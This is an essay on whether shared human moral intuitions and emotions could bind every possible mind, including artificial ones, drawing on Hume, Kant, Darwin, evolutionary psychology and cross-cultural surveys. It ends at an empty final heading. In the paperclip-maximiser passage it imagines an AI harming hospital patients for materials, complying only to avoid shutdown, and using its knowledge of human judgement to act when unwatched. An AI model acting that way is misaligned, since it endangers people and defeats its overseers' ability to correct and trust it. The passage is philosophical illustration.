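# Universal moral intuitions, the is-ought gap and the space of possible minds

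## The question, and where it came from

Most people seem to react in similar ways to cruelty, cheating and betrayal, and moral philosophers have long disagreed about what, if anything, follows from these reactions. Some take them as evidence of right and wrong. Some go further and hold that the same right and wrong would apply to any thinking creature, even one that doesn't feel as people do. Researchers use psychology and anthropology to study the reactions, ethics to work out what they can prove, and, more recently, thought experiments about artificial minds that would lack them.

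A *moral intuition* is a judgement that an act is right or wrong which comes quickly, without conscious reasoning, and usually with feeling. Someone who sees a man kick a dog does not first work out that he has done wrong. A *human universal* is a trait that turns up in every known human society, though not necessarily in every individual; language is one, even though some people never learn to speak. Together the two ideas suggest an argument in three steps:

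1. Humans share innate moral responses.
2. These shared responses show what people ought to do.
3. What people ought to do, every possible mind ought to do.

Each step can fail on its own. The responses might vary more than they seem to, or people might learn them, just as people everywhere learn to cook. Either would defeat the argument, but its conclusion could still be true. The Victorian philosopher Frances Power Cobbe believed in a moral law for all intelligent beings. Yet she argued in 1874 that sympathy is neither innate nor universal, as Alison Stone explains in *Frances Power Cobbe*, her edition of Cobbe's essays. Cobbe thought early humans instead naturally felt "heteropathy", or pleasure at someone else's pain.

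Heteropathy is also a problem for the inference from a shared response to an "ought". If everyone were born with some of it, nobody would conclude that gloating is a duty. Kinder instincts raise the same doubt. Charles Darwin observed in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that social animals extend their sympathy and help only to members of their own group, not to the whole species. A human instinct with that limit could be universal, but this would hardly show that a stranger's pain does not matter. Deciding which responses are worth following therefore requires some criterion other than how many people have them.

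A response that all people share may not guide every mind well. Suppose that people everywhere find the smell of rotting meat foul. Their disgust is a good guide for them, because the meat would make them ill, but a vulture can eat it safely. The "ought" here is prudential, but a moral "ought" might work the same way, and hold only for creatures that have the response.

The last two steps are also hard to hold together. If shared responses show what people ought to do because morality consists of those responses, then morality seems not to apply to a mind that lacks them. If they show it because they detect something that exists independently of them, as eyes detect a wall, then the argument might apply to other minds, but it depends on that independent thing and no longer on the responses being shared.

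*Sentimentalism*, the view that moral judgements rest on feeling and not on reason alone, fits most easily with the idea that morality consists of responses. *Moral realism*, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone feels or believes about them, fits with the idea that morality is there to be discovered. Sentimentalism's traditional opponent is rationalism, which holds that reason by itself can tell right from wrong. Many rationalists have also been realists, but rationalism is about how people make moral judgements, while realism is about what makes those judgements true.

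### Applying, accepting and moving

The phrase "holds for every mind" also needs care. A stock example in discussions of artificial intelligence is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical agent whose only final goal (the only thing it pursues for its own sake) is to increase the number of paperclips. Suppose it is far cleverer than any human, needs wire, and could make it from the steel beds in a nearby hospital. Ought it to leave the beds alone?

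The question might be whether the requirement *applies* to the maximiser, so that it does wrong if it tips the patients out. Requirements can apply to those who reject them, just as a speed limit covers a driver who thinks it absurd. Or the question might be whether the maximiser would *accept* the requirement, and agree on reflection that it ought to leave the beds alone. Or it might be whether the requirement would *move* the maximiser, that is, motivate it to comply.

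Any of these could hold without the others. The maximiser might do wrong and never agree that it does. It might agree and melt the beds anyway, as smokers agree that they should stop and then keep smoking, though most smokers feel some pull to stop and the maximiser might feel none. Or it might leave the beds alone only because the staff would otherwise switch it off, in which case it complies without accepting anything. Understanding moral judgments is also different from accepting them. A capable maximiser could predict better than most people which acts a jury would condemn, and use that knowledge to act when nobody is watching.

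It is easy to argue for one of these and then claim another. Philosophers would care about a proof that the maximiser would be doing wrong, but a patient in one of the beds would want to know whether the maximiser would stop.

### Hume's point of prudence

The worry about minds without human feelings is much older than computers. On 16 March 1740 the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote to Francis Hutcheson, professor of moral philosophy at Glasgow, quoting two sentences from the draft third volume of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. In the first, Hume claimed that when you call an action vicious, you mean only that, given how you are made, you feel blame when you contemplate it. In the second, he concluded that virtue and vice are like sounds, colours, heat and cold, which the science of the day placed in the perceiver's mind and not in objects. He asked Hutcheson, as "a point of prudence",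 whether he had put this too strongly.

He wished he could avoid the conclusion that, if sentiment alone determines morality, it "regards only human nature and human life". He argued that reason is the same in all rational beings, so a morality based on reason would be the same for all of them. But sentiments may differ, and only experience could assure us that another kind of being shares ours. We have no experience of beings superior to us. They may have given us these feelings to guide how we live, as they gave us bodily sensations, without having any such feelings themselves. This was a dangerous thing to suggest about God, which is why prudence was a concern. The argument doesn't require the other being to be superior, so it applies equally to the maximiser.

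In the *Treatise*, Hume describes his opponents as believing in eternal fitnesses of things, "the same to every rational being that considers them", which oblige even the Deity. He knew he was giving up such universal obligations when he argued, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), that the relations reason discovers are never enough to make an act a crime. A young tree that overtops and destroys its parent stands in the same relation to it as Nero did to the mother he murdered, yet nobody blames the tree. A rationalist can answer that the cases differ because a tree has no reason and no will. The maximiser has both, or something very like them, so it is a harder case for the rationalist.

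Nero himself is a closer parallel. Hume contrasts him with Oedipus, who did not know that the man he killed was his father. Nero knew all the facts, but revenge, fear or self-interest had overcome his feelings of duty and humanity. More information would not have helped him, and it would help even less with the maximiser, which never had those feelings.

By 1751 the conclusion that had troubled Hume in the letter was part of his theory. He now held that the standard of reason rests on the nature of things, and not even God could alter it, whereas the standard of moral taste comes from the way animals are made. Reason works out which acts do good and which do harm, and a feeling for human happiness makes us prefer the good ones. Elsewhere in the *Enquiry*, Hume includes among the arguments for basing morals on sentiment the claim that truth procures "only the cool assent of the understanding".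 This claim concerns what moves a mind, which is a separate question from the letter's worry about whether other minds share our sentiments at all. If this claim is right, a being could accept every true statement put to it and behave exactly as before.

### Kant starts from the other end

Immanuel Kant started from the premise that morality binds all rational beings. In the *Groundwork* (1785), he wrote that the command not to lie is "valid not merely for human beings". He argued that a moral law must carry absolute necessity, and that moral philosophy must therefore have a pure part, free of anything empirical or drawn from anthropology.

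Kant and Hume both accept that a morality resting on human feeling would extend no further than human feeling can be known to extend. Hume thinks morality does rest on feeling, so he concludes (unhappily, in 1740) that its reach is limited. Kant denies that morality can rest on feeling, because he thinks its reach is unlimited. For him, evidence that every society on earth condemns lying would be the wrong kind of support for a universal morality, however strong it looked, because it would be one more fact about people.

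In the preface, Kant treats the law's wider reach as evident from the common idea of duty. This is weak support, since the idea might be common only among humans. His fuller argument, from the nature of a rational will, comes later in the book. His claim is about which beings the law applies to, not whether it would motivate them. Humans, for example, often lie even though the law applies to them.

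### Darwin's bees and Cobbe's objection

Darwin read Kant's *Metaphysics of Ethics* because Cobbe recommended it when they met in Wales in 1869. In a letter that the Darwin Correspondence Project tentatively dates to March 1870, Darwin remarked how differently two men could look at the same points, with Kant "looking exclusively into his own mind" and himself "looking from the outside thro' apes & savages".

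Looking at morality from the outside, Darwin proposed that any animal with well-marked social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as the human one. The social instinct is always present, whereas hunger is strong for an hour, then fades and is hard to recall vividly. An animal with a good memory cannot help comparing the two, and it will feel dissatisfied whenever it has let the lasting instinct give way to the brief one. Once the group has language, it can tell each member what it expects, and habit strengthens the whole process.

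This explains why a creature would have a sense of "ought", but not what it would feel it ought to do. Darwin illustrated this with an extreme case. If people grew up under precisely the conditions of hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Unlike Hume's superior beings, who might have no moral feelings, these people would have human intelligence and real consciences, yet they would consider fratricide right.

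Cobbe reviewed the book within months, in an essay called "Darwinism in Morals", and thought its saddest doctrine was the one about the bees. In the text that Stone reprints, she accepts that circumstances change duties. If nobody needed food, there would be no duty to feed the hungry, and among immortals there could be no murder. She compares morality to geometry. A triangle is always half the rectangle with the same base and height, but a farmer has to measure his field to find out whether it is such a triangle. Moral principles, she argued, are fixed in the same way, and only their application varies. But she thought Darwin had imagined a conscience with its principles reversed, since no stretching of "benevolence" could cover what worker bees do to drones. The moral sense would then be a compass with "no pole at all", and God's own code might include every cruelty.

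She also appealed to history. She claimed that peoples who had killed infants and the old for thousands of years because it was useful had never come to see it as a duty, and she concluded that usefulness does not turn into conscience. Her ethnography was sweeping and second-hand. Even if she was right about every case, all of them were human, and a pattern in human consciences cannot settle what a non-human conscience would be like.

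Darwin first replied through his wife, Emma, who wrote to Cobbe on 14 April 1871 that, in his view, the principle of acting for the good of the community and the species would "still hold sovereign sway" even among intelligent bees. He made a similar point in the second edition of the *Descent* in 1874. It is a good reply because it uses Cobbe's own distinction between a principle and its application: the bees follow the same principle in different circumstances. Henry Sidgwick, the Cambridge moral philosopher, also thought that Cobbe had misread Darwin, though he added that "a superior bee" would look for some milder way of controlling the population. Darwin doubted this, pointing out that humans had often resorted to female infanticide.

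Hallvard Lillehammer argues in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man* that if the good of the community vindicates the bees, it also vindicates infanticide wherever infanticide serves the community, and that Darwin would probably not have wanted to say so. Darwin never explains when a change of circumstances justifies a change of moral belief and when it merely causes one.

Lillehammer calls the underlying problem the contingency challenge. If humans had evolved differently, they would have held different moral beliefs even if the moral facts had stayed the same, so it is unclear why they should trust the beliefs they have. Sidgwick's quick answer was that every human faculty, including the one for higher mathematics, has a long history of development, and that a history which discredited conscience would discredit them all. Lillehammer replies that the problem is how easily conscience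 could have developed differently. Beliefs about ordinary physical objects probably could not have varied so much, because creatures need them to get around.

Sidgwick has a better answer available, because he held that a few moral principles are self-evident. One is that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's. On this view, the possibility of bee-people who fail to see that principle gives us no reason to doubt it, just as the possibility of creatures who cannot add gives us no reason to doubt that two and three make five. Lillehammer objects that principles general enough to be self-evident may be too general to guide anyone in a particular case, such as whether to kill one's brothers.

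Darwin's defence applies more narrowly than Sidgwick's because it depends on a community. His theory begins with an animal that takes pleasure in the company of its fellows, and people and bees can share "the good of the community" as common ground only because both live in communities. The paperclip maximiser has no fellows, and no lasting social instinct that it could feel dissatisfied about having acted against. Nothing in Darwin's account suggests that intelligence alone would give it a conscience of any kind.

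## Why humans would share the same emotions

Darwin's theory of conscience needs the members of a species to have much the same social instincts. Humans might not, because no two people except identical twins have the same genes, and if genes help to build minds, some people might be born with emotional equipment that others lack. John Tooby, an anthropologist, and Leda Cosmides, a psychologist, helped to found evolutionary psychology, which studies the mind as a product of natural selection. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990), they accepted that every person is genetically unique, but argued that the complicated parts of the mind must be nearly the same in everyone.

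### Six genes and a million people

Biologists call a trait an adaptation if it spread because it helped its bearers, or their relatives, to reproduce. A complex adaptation such as the eye has many interdependent parts and takes many genes to build. Tooby and Cosmides compare it to a car engine, which will run with a slightly worn part but not with a part of a radically different design, unless the other parts change to match. In sexual reproduction, each parent passes on a random half of their genes, so children won't inherit a full set of genes that works well together in their mother unless their father has the same ones.

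Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, an essay by a writer on artificial intelligence, put numbers on this. Suppose that an adaptation needs six genes, that one person in ten has each of them, and that having one makes nobody more likely to have another. The chance that a given person has all six is

(1/10)⁶ = 1/1,000,000.

Only one in 100,000 people who carry any given one of the six genes also has the other five. The gene therefore does nothing for almost everyone who carries it, and selection can barely favor it. Even the one person in a million who has all six is unlikely to pass them on together. If she has one copy of each gene, and they are on different chromosomes, each child has a 1 in 64 chance of inheriting all six from her.

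If 99 people in 100 have each gene instead, about 94% of people have all six, and each gene is useful to nearly everyone who carries it. Complex adaptations must therefore evolve one gene at a time. Gene A spreads because it is useful alone. Once nearly everyone has A, a gene B that improves on what A does is useful to nearly everyone too, so it also spreads, and later genes follow in the same way. By the time the adaptation has dozens of parts, the whole species has it. In Yudkowsky's example, two birds both have wings, though one may have slightly smoother feathers. The later genes also tend to fix A in place, because a change to A that would once have been an improvement may now stop B from working.

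Tooby and Cosmides use the apparent exception of men and women, who have different and very complex organs, to support the argument. If only women carried the genes for a womb, and only men the genes for male organs, children would get a random mixture and could not reproduce. Instead, both sexes carry almost all the genes for both designs, and a gene on the Y chromosome switches between them. Alligators have no such gene, and the temperature of the egg determines their sex. Among ants, diet determines whether a female becomes a worker or a queen. Similarly, the dutiful worker bees in Darwin's example would have no genes for duty that the queen lacked.

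People still vary a great deal genetically, and Tooby and Cosmides thought that much of this variation exists because of disease. A germ that has adapted to one person's proteins has to adapt again in a neighbour whose proteins differ. Tooby and Cosmides imagine three houses, one of wood, one of brick and one of stone. Termites from the wooden house can't eat the other two, but all three have the same floor plan.

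### One nature, many customs

People's feelings and behavior vary widely across cultures, but Tooby and Cosmides argue that this is compatible with a shared psychology. They distinguish *innate psychology*, the evolved mechanisms that people share, from *manifest psychology*, which is what people feel and do. The same mechanism can produce different results in different circumstances. For example, a child in a Yanomamö village in the Amazon could expect a good deal of fighting in life, whereas a child in a !Kung San band in southern Africa could expect relative peace. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that a shared mechanism sets children's readiness for violence by using early experience, such as violent treatment at home, as a sample of the world ahead. Two adults with the same mechanism could therefore differ greatly in temper.

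They also say that everyone has a mechanism that can produce a snake phobia, and that seeing other people's fear helps to trigger it. But some people need stronger cues than others, whether because of their genes or their experience. An observer would see that one person fears snakes and another does not, and might wrongly conclude that the second person lacks the mechanism.

Heritability figures can mislead in a similar way. Heritability measures how much of the *difference* between people comes from differences in their genes. Having two legs at birth has a heritability of zero because virtually everyone is born with them, even though genes build legs. A finding that differences in anger are highly heritable would not show that some people lack the machinery for anger.

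The anthropologist Renato Rosaldo studied the Ilongot of the Philippines, who practised headhunting, and wrote in 1984 that he came to understand the practice only after his wife's death. *The Universality of Emotion* (Irish, 2025), a survey of the debate across eight disciplines, classes his view as partly universalist. If Rosaldo was right, he and the headhunters shared a kind of grief, though they responded to it very differently.

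Some regularities appear in human behaviour as well as in the mechanisms behind it. The anthropologist Donald E. Brown drew up a list of human universals, features so common that fieldworkers hardly think them worth reporting. Yudkowsky picks out humour, storytelling, marriage rituals, promises, secrets and sexual jealousy from this list. The list is better evidence that these things are universal than that they are innate. People everywhere might make promises because promises are useful to anyone who has to cooperate over months or years. Irish notes that emotions, too, might be universal because every child meets certain situations. For example, everyone sometimes fails to get what they want, so everyone learns what frustration is like.

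The distinction between innate and manifest psychology also makes the theory harder to refute. If one people is gentle and another cruel, a defender can attribute both to the same mechanism. Tooby and Cosmides therefore ask for evidence of design, meaning that a mechanism's responses should fit the circumstances in ways that would have helped our ancestors reproduce. Researchers have to show this separately for each emotion, since the arithmetic about genes doesn't establish it.

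Human nature in this sense can't rule out much either. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that no human could hold a moral stance that was really contrary to human nature. Headhunting, for example, must be compatible with human nature, since humans have done it.

### What recombination leaves open

Other readers thought that Yudkowsky had overstated the biology. He wrote that gene A must become nearly universal before there is much selection for a gene B that depends on it. One reader correctly replied that B can spread when only a fifth of the population has A, as long as B does not harm the rest. If B gives people who also have A 5% more children, and one person in five has A, then B's average advantage is 1%, which is still enough to spread a gene through a large population. The two genes can therefore become common together, without either having to become universal first.

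With six rare genes, however, the advantage shrinks by a factor of 100,000, not five, so the reply fails in that case. The strength of the argument depends on how many genes must occur together. Tooby and Cosmides acknowledge this and accept that adaptations that need only one gene can differ between populations. The ability of some adults to digest milk is an example.

A more serious objection is that selection can preserve variety. If birds learn to look for brown moths, green moths survive better until green becomes more common and the birds learn to look for it instead, so neither colour replaces the other. The same could be true of social behaviour, because a cheat does well among trusting people and badly among other cheats. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and it could in principle preserve two kinds of people indefinitely.

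Tooby and Cosmides accept this too, but they deny that each kind could have its own large set of genes, since interbreeding would scramble them. Everyone would have to carry the genetic instructions for both kinds, and a gene or an early experience would determine which kind a person became. One of Yudkowsky's readers mentioned the giant cuttlefish, in which some males fight for mates and others disguise themselves as females to slip past the fighters. This fits the theory if every male carries the instructions for both types.

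Yudkowsky allows only one exception to psychological unity, the difference between the sexes, and asks why a switch gene would persist in two forms when the better one should replace the other. Frequency-dependent selection can preserve both, because neither form is better at every frequency. So the recombination argument can't rule out a permanent minority in whom sympathy never switches on, even if they all carry the genes for it. Whether psychopaths are such a minority has to be settled by clinical evidence. In 1990 Tooby and Cosmides knew of no personality trait that had passed their tests for this kind of strategy. They also expected genetic switches for personality to be rare, because an animal usually does better if it assesses its situation before deciding how to behave.

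Even if everyone has an active mechanism for pity, this tells us little about how much pity each person feels. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay complained that the theory predicts only that a person will feel some unknown amount of it, or none if the mechanism is broken. Tooby and Cosmides would agree that the amount can vary, since they think one person can be quicker to anger than another although both have the same mechanism for aggression. They also thought the best threshold for anger was unlikely to be exactly the same everywhere, so selection might slowly have produced small differences between populations. But they cite estimates that 85% of human genetic variation lies within local groups and only 7% between "races". If people do inherit different capacities for pity, the biggest differences are therefore probably between people in the same local group.

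Shared emotional machinery also doesn't determine whom people pity. All humans could have it and still pity only members of their own group, as Darwin described social animals feeling sympathy only within theirs. Moral disagreements are often about who should be pitied. People who argue about the treatment of prisoners don't usually doubt that humans can feel pity, but they disagree about whether prisoners should get any.

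### The dispute over basic emotions

The recombination argument implies that if humans have complex innate machinery for anger, nearly all of them have it, but it can't establish that such machinery exists. Yudkowsky thought anthropology had settled this. He wrote that people in every known culture seem to feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions, and he called this "a startling confirmation of evolutionary biology". Psychologists disagree about this much more than he suggests.

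The six emotions come from what psychologists call basic emotion theory. Darwin claimed in 1872 that the main human expressions are the same throughout the world. In the 1960s the psychologist Silvan Tomkins proposed that each basic emotion has an innate programme in the brain, which sets off a fixed pattern of feelings, bodily changes and facial movements. His student Paul Ekman and others then tested whether people in different cultures could recognise emotions from faces. Irish reports that people recognised them much more often than chance would predict.

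Critics replied that many of these studies had asked people to choose from a short list of emotion words, and that the words help people to see an emotion in a face. They also found that one expression can signal several emotions, and that people who feel a basic emotion often don't make the expected face. The best-known critic, Lisa Feldman Barrett, holds that there is no innate programme for anger. In her theory, the brain uses learned concepts to constantly predict and interpret signals from the body and the surroundings, and we use the word "anger" for a varied collection of the results. She does think that people share some simpler ingredients of emotion, such as the capacity to feel good or bad, calm or agitated. If she is right, recombination might explain why everyone has these ingredients, but it would not explain anger.

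Brain scans have not settled the question. Early researchers hoped to find a brain region for each emotion, such as the amygdala for fear, but this proved too simple. In 2012 a review of imaging studies by Kristen Lindquist, Barrett and others found no specific brain basis for any of the usual emotions. In 2016 Heini Saarimäki and colleagues looked for patterns across the whole brain and reported that each of the six emotions had a distinguishable pattern that was consistent across people. Barrett and a colleague replied that activity still varies widely between instances of the same emotion, which they would not expect if each emotion had a fixed signature.

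Anthropologists have also described peoples who seem to lack one of the six emotions, such as sadness among Tahitians and anger among the Utku Inuit. The psychologist W. Gerrod Parrott suggests that researchers should look for what differently named emotions have in common. English "anger", Japanese *ikari* and *song*, a word from the Pacific atoll of Ifaluk, name different emotions, but in all three a person sees something as interfering with what they care about and wants to stop it. Parrott calls this common core an "ur-emotion". It is more plausibly universal than the full English emotion, but it is also less specific, so people can share it and still disagree about what counts as interference and what they may do about it.

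Irish concludes that the question of universality is far from settled. He is a literary scholar and says he is an outsider to most of these fields, so his survey is a better guide to who holds which view than to who is right. He does show that the defenders of basic emotions have changed their position. Andrea Scarantino, for instance, now argues for evolved programmes in which learning affects both what triggers them and what people do as a result. Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner asked people to rate their responses to 2,185 short videos, and found at least 27 kinds of emotional experience, with no sharp boundaries between them. Many researchers now look for some combination of biology and culture, as Irish does. In one survey he cites, 88% of emotion researchers agreed that there is compelling evidence for universals in "any aspect of emotion", a phrase so broad that it might cover even Barrett's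 shared ingredients.

The newer theories are easier to believe than the old one, but they are less help for building a morality on shared feelings. If people learn what triggers disgust, they could all feel it and still differ over whether they feel it at a corpse, a foreigner or a bribe. Most of the six emotions are also not especially moral. Anger and disgust often accompany condemnation, but surprise has little to do with right and wrong. Researchers have proposed that compassion is also an adaptation, while cultural psychologists report that shame does not mean the same thing everywhere.

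### Shared descent

Suppose, even so, that Yudkowsky was right about the six emotions, and that everyone has pity and guilt as well. Recombination would help explain why, but only because humans belong to one interbreeding population. It makes members of a species similar to one another, whatever their traits are. If intelligent creatures on another planet reproduced sexually, the same argument would give us reason to expect that they shared their complex emotions with one another, but no reason to expect that they shared them with us.

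Tooby and Cosmides argue that in principle a mental mechanism could connect any input to any behaviour. The smell of excrement, for instance, repels humans and attracts dung flies. Similarly, a cry of pain sometimes moves humans to help because of how human minds work, but another creature might hear it as a sign of food.

The argument gives even less reason to expect human emotions in a machine. Evolution has to build complex adaptations in small steps, and sexual reproduction keeps them common within a species. An engineer faces neither limit and can change many parts of a design at once. Yudkowsky complains about films in which an artificial intelligence stays calm until somebody provokes it, then gets angry with a human facial expression. He thinks scriptwriters find this natural because people assume any mind they meet will have joy and anger. But all the people they have met inherited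 those emotions from shared ancestors.

His example of something alien is natural selection, which has produced wings and eyes without feeling anything. This shows that complex design doesn't require emotion. It is weaker evidence about minds, because natural selection doesn't think, and a thinking machine might need something like fear or curiosity to work well. Its builders might also copy human emotions into it on purpose. But it would not have them by descent, which is the recombination argument's only reason for expecting people to have them.

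## How far moral judgements agree across cultures, infants and clinical cases

The recombination argument is a reason to expect people to share whatever complex innate emotions they have, but we can't infer from it whether they reach the same moral verdicts. People can share a morality in several ways. Two societies might share only a capacity to moralise. Members of both would judge some acts wrong, and not merely dislike them, but they might pick different acts. The two societies might also agree that certain acts are good, such as keeping promises and caring for parents. Or they might rank these acts the same way, so that both give the same answer when someone can keep a promise only by neglecting a sick parent.

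### Seven values in sixty societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for moral values shared across cultures in ethnographies, the accounts anthropologists write after living among a people. They were testing morality-as-cooperation, the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to the problems of living together. They took the problems from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on what others choose. For example, two people who want the same field can avoid a damaging fight if the weaker gives way, if they divide the field, or if they leave it to whoever had it first. The theory therefore predicts that people will approve of deference, fair division and respect for property. By similar reasoning, it predicts approval of helping kin, helping one's group, bravery, and reciprocity, which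 covers both returning favours and avenging injuries.

The 60 societies are a stratified random sample from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. The sample covers six regions of the world and was designed to limit the risk of counting one tradition twice because neighbours had shared it. Each society has at least 1,200 pages in the archive and was studied by at least one trained fieldworker who knew the language and stayed for more than a year. Curry and colleagues collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, from sources published between 1704 and 2009. Two of them read every paragraph, and a third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, read the 1,426 that seemed relevant. Once the three had resolved their disagreements, they had 962 observations of a society treating one of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad.

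In 961 of the 962 paragraphs, the society treated the behaviour as good. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia. One ethnographer reported that they admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk record that they approved of respecting property.

| Behaviour | Observations of approval | Societies in which coders found approval |
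|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 214 | 47 of 60 (78%) |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 (73%) |
| Reciprocity | 151 | 43 (72%) |
| Bravery | 101 | 32 (53%) |
| Deference to superiors | 133 | 35 (58%) |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 9 (15%) |
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 (90%) |

Most of the gaps probably come from what ethnographers happened to write down, because coders found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive (a correlation of 0.43). But the evidence on fair division is thin, with nothing known about it in 51 of the 60 societies. The coders also disagreed most about fair division at first, because the third coder had counted praise for any kind of sharing, including gifts to relatives.

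The coding rules also make the near-perfect score less impressive. A paragraph counted as showing approval if it merely mentioned "family loyalty" or "property rights", but words like "loyalty" and "bravery" already imply approval in English. An ethnographer who calls a warrior brave usually means that people admired him. If they had thought him a fool, she would probably have called him reckless. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the ethnographers' vocabulary.

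The survey found no society that blamed parents for feeding their children or praised men for betraying their friends, though it would still have picked one up. John Locke claimed in 1690 that almost every rule of virtue is condemned by some whole society. These results are evidence against his claim, at least for rules as general as "help your family".

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the survey to the other 196 societies in the archive by using a computer to count words. They listed words for upholding or violating each of the seven values, then expanded the lists with WordNet, a database of related English words. They had to remove many of its suggestions by hand. For example, they had listed "member" under group loyalty, and the suggestions included synonyms for male genitalia. They again found most of the seven values in most societies and in every region,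 with minor differences between regions and between ways of getting food. The results for the original 60 societies agreed with the hand coding well enough that they considered the method validated.

A word count shows what ethnographers wrote about more reliably than what people approved of. A report that young men honour their elders would score much the same as a complaint that they no longer do. The second study broadens the finding but is not an independent check, because it used the same archive as the first and shares an author with it.

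### Disputes about the list

*Current Anthropology* printed several comments with the first study. The psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people everywhere also moralise about sex and the treatment of corpses. He thought that people in any community would condemn someone who walked up to a stranger and punched him in the face. Hitting is not one of the seven uncooperative acts. Curry and colleagues replied that people judge harm by its context, condemning an unprovoked attack but approving of self-defence and punishment. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban gave examples of norms that seem to have little to do with cooperation, such as the Indian prohibition on killing cows. A later review, *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, objects that the theory neglects disgust and ideas of purity.

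These are objections to the theory that morality consists of cooperation, and they barely weaken the idea of a shared list. If Bloom is right about hitting, the list is longer than the seven items.

Bloom's other objection concerns the capacity to moralise. He asked why people see cooperation as a duty rather than simply liking it, as most people like ice cream. Rats and dogs cooperate and respond differently to cooperative and uncooperative animals, but presumably they have no idea of an obligation. A society could in principle reward helpful people and avoid selfish ones without thinking that anyone had done wrong. The ethnographies suggest that real societies go further. Among the Amhara of Ethiopia, for instance, neglecting one's kin is, according to one ethnography, a "shameful deviation" that reveals an evil character. The coders found at least one of the seven values in every society,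 so the capacity to moralise is a strong candidate for a human universal, though they also counted weaker terms such as "good".

### When values conflict

Curry and colleagues could record whether a society held a value but not how strongly. They had the impression that societies ranked the values differently, with some putting family before group and others doing the opposite. Some societies had an overwhelming duty of revenge, whereas others cared more about keeping the group together. The coders noted 18 other passages in which two of the seven values conflicted, half of them between family and group. The ethnographers described these as real conflicts, in which neither value was bad.

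People within a single tradition can disagree in the same way. In his comment on the study, the philosopher David Wong recalls that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, held that a son should do what is right rather than follow his father when the two conflict. Both men believed in honouring fathers and condemned theft, so a survey of their values would have shown complete agreement.

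A survey listed in Curry and colleagues' supplement provides some evidence for a shared ranking of crimes. People in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia broadly agreed on which offences were worse and how much punishment each deserved. But agreeing on which crimes are worse is easier than agreeing on what to do when every option violates a duty.

The best-known studies of such choices use trolley dilemmas. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (Edmond Awad and colleagues, 2020) compared three of them. In each, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes, and the intervention will kill one. In the Switch case, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a side track where one person is standing. In the Loop case, the side track leads back to the main one, so the five survive only because the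 trolley hits the one person and stops. In the Footbridge case, the bystander has to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path.

In all 42 countries, people were most willing to accept the sacrifice in Switch, less willing in Loop, and least willing in Footbridge. On average across countries, about 81% accepted it in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The participants had chosen to visit a website about moral dilemmas, so they do not represent their countries well. Even so, chance seems unlikely to explain why the order was the same in every country.

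Acceptance of sacrificing one person to save five varied a great deal between countries, and it was lower where people find it hard to leave their existing relationships and form new ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that refusing to sacrifice someone signals that you are a safe friend to have, which matters more when friends are hard to replace. Countries share an order for the three cases but do not agree on whether the sacrifice is acceptable. Average acceptance of the push in Footbridge is close to half, so most people in one country could approve of it while most people in another would not.

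Economic experiments have found similar differences over fairness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A second player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a first player who expected this would offer almost nothing. Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people play the game in 15 small-scale societies (*In Search of Homo Economicus*, 2001). The average offer in industrial societies is typically about 44%. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon the average was 26%, and the second players rejected only one offer. Among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who need large crews and divide each whale by elaborate rules, the average was 58%.

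The Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea often rejected offers of more than half. In their societies, accepting a large gift creates a debt that the giver can call in later, so a generous offer can be unwelcome. Pure selfishness did not explain the results in any of the 15 societies. Average offers were higher where people traded more in markets and gained more from working with people outside their families. The game doesn't directly measure moral judgements, and players may make generous offers only because they fear rejection. But the results suggest that two societies can both care about dividing things fairly and have quite different ideas of what is fair.

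People within one society don't always agree on this either. Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other to earn a shared sum. The player who did more work thought dividing the money in proportion to the work was fairer, while the other thought equal shares were fairer.

### Kin, strangers and enemies

People who agree that an act is good can also disagree about who is owed it. In the codebook that Curry and colleagues gave their coders, respect for property includes not stealing "from your group at least", and helping the group includes favouring its members and going to war to defend it. Two neighbouring peoples could therefore get full marks for property, loyalty and bravery while raiding each other's cattle. Each might see its own raiders as heroes and the other side's as thieves, because they apply the same list of values to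 different people.

Revenge raises the same problem. Curry and colleagues count it as a form of reciprocity, and cite an earlier survey in which 90 of 168 societies considered it legitimate for a victim's kin to take vengeance as a group. In 38 of those societies it was a moral duty. A universal norm of reciprocity may therefore do little to protect members of the killer's family who had no part in the killing.

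Where an act happens also affects how severely people condemn it. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, described wrongs such as theft and violence to people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies. On the whole, people condemned an act less if it had happened long ago or far away, or if an authority figure had said it was acceptable. This is what we would expect if moral judgement evolved to help people get along with their neighbours, as Fessler and colleagues suggest. But the tendency to care less about distant wrongs may be as widely shared as the disapproval of theft, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to find in human intuitions a rule that protects everybody.

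### Accidents and intentions

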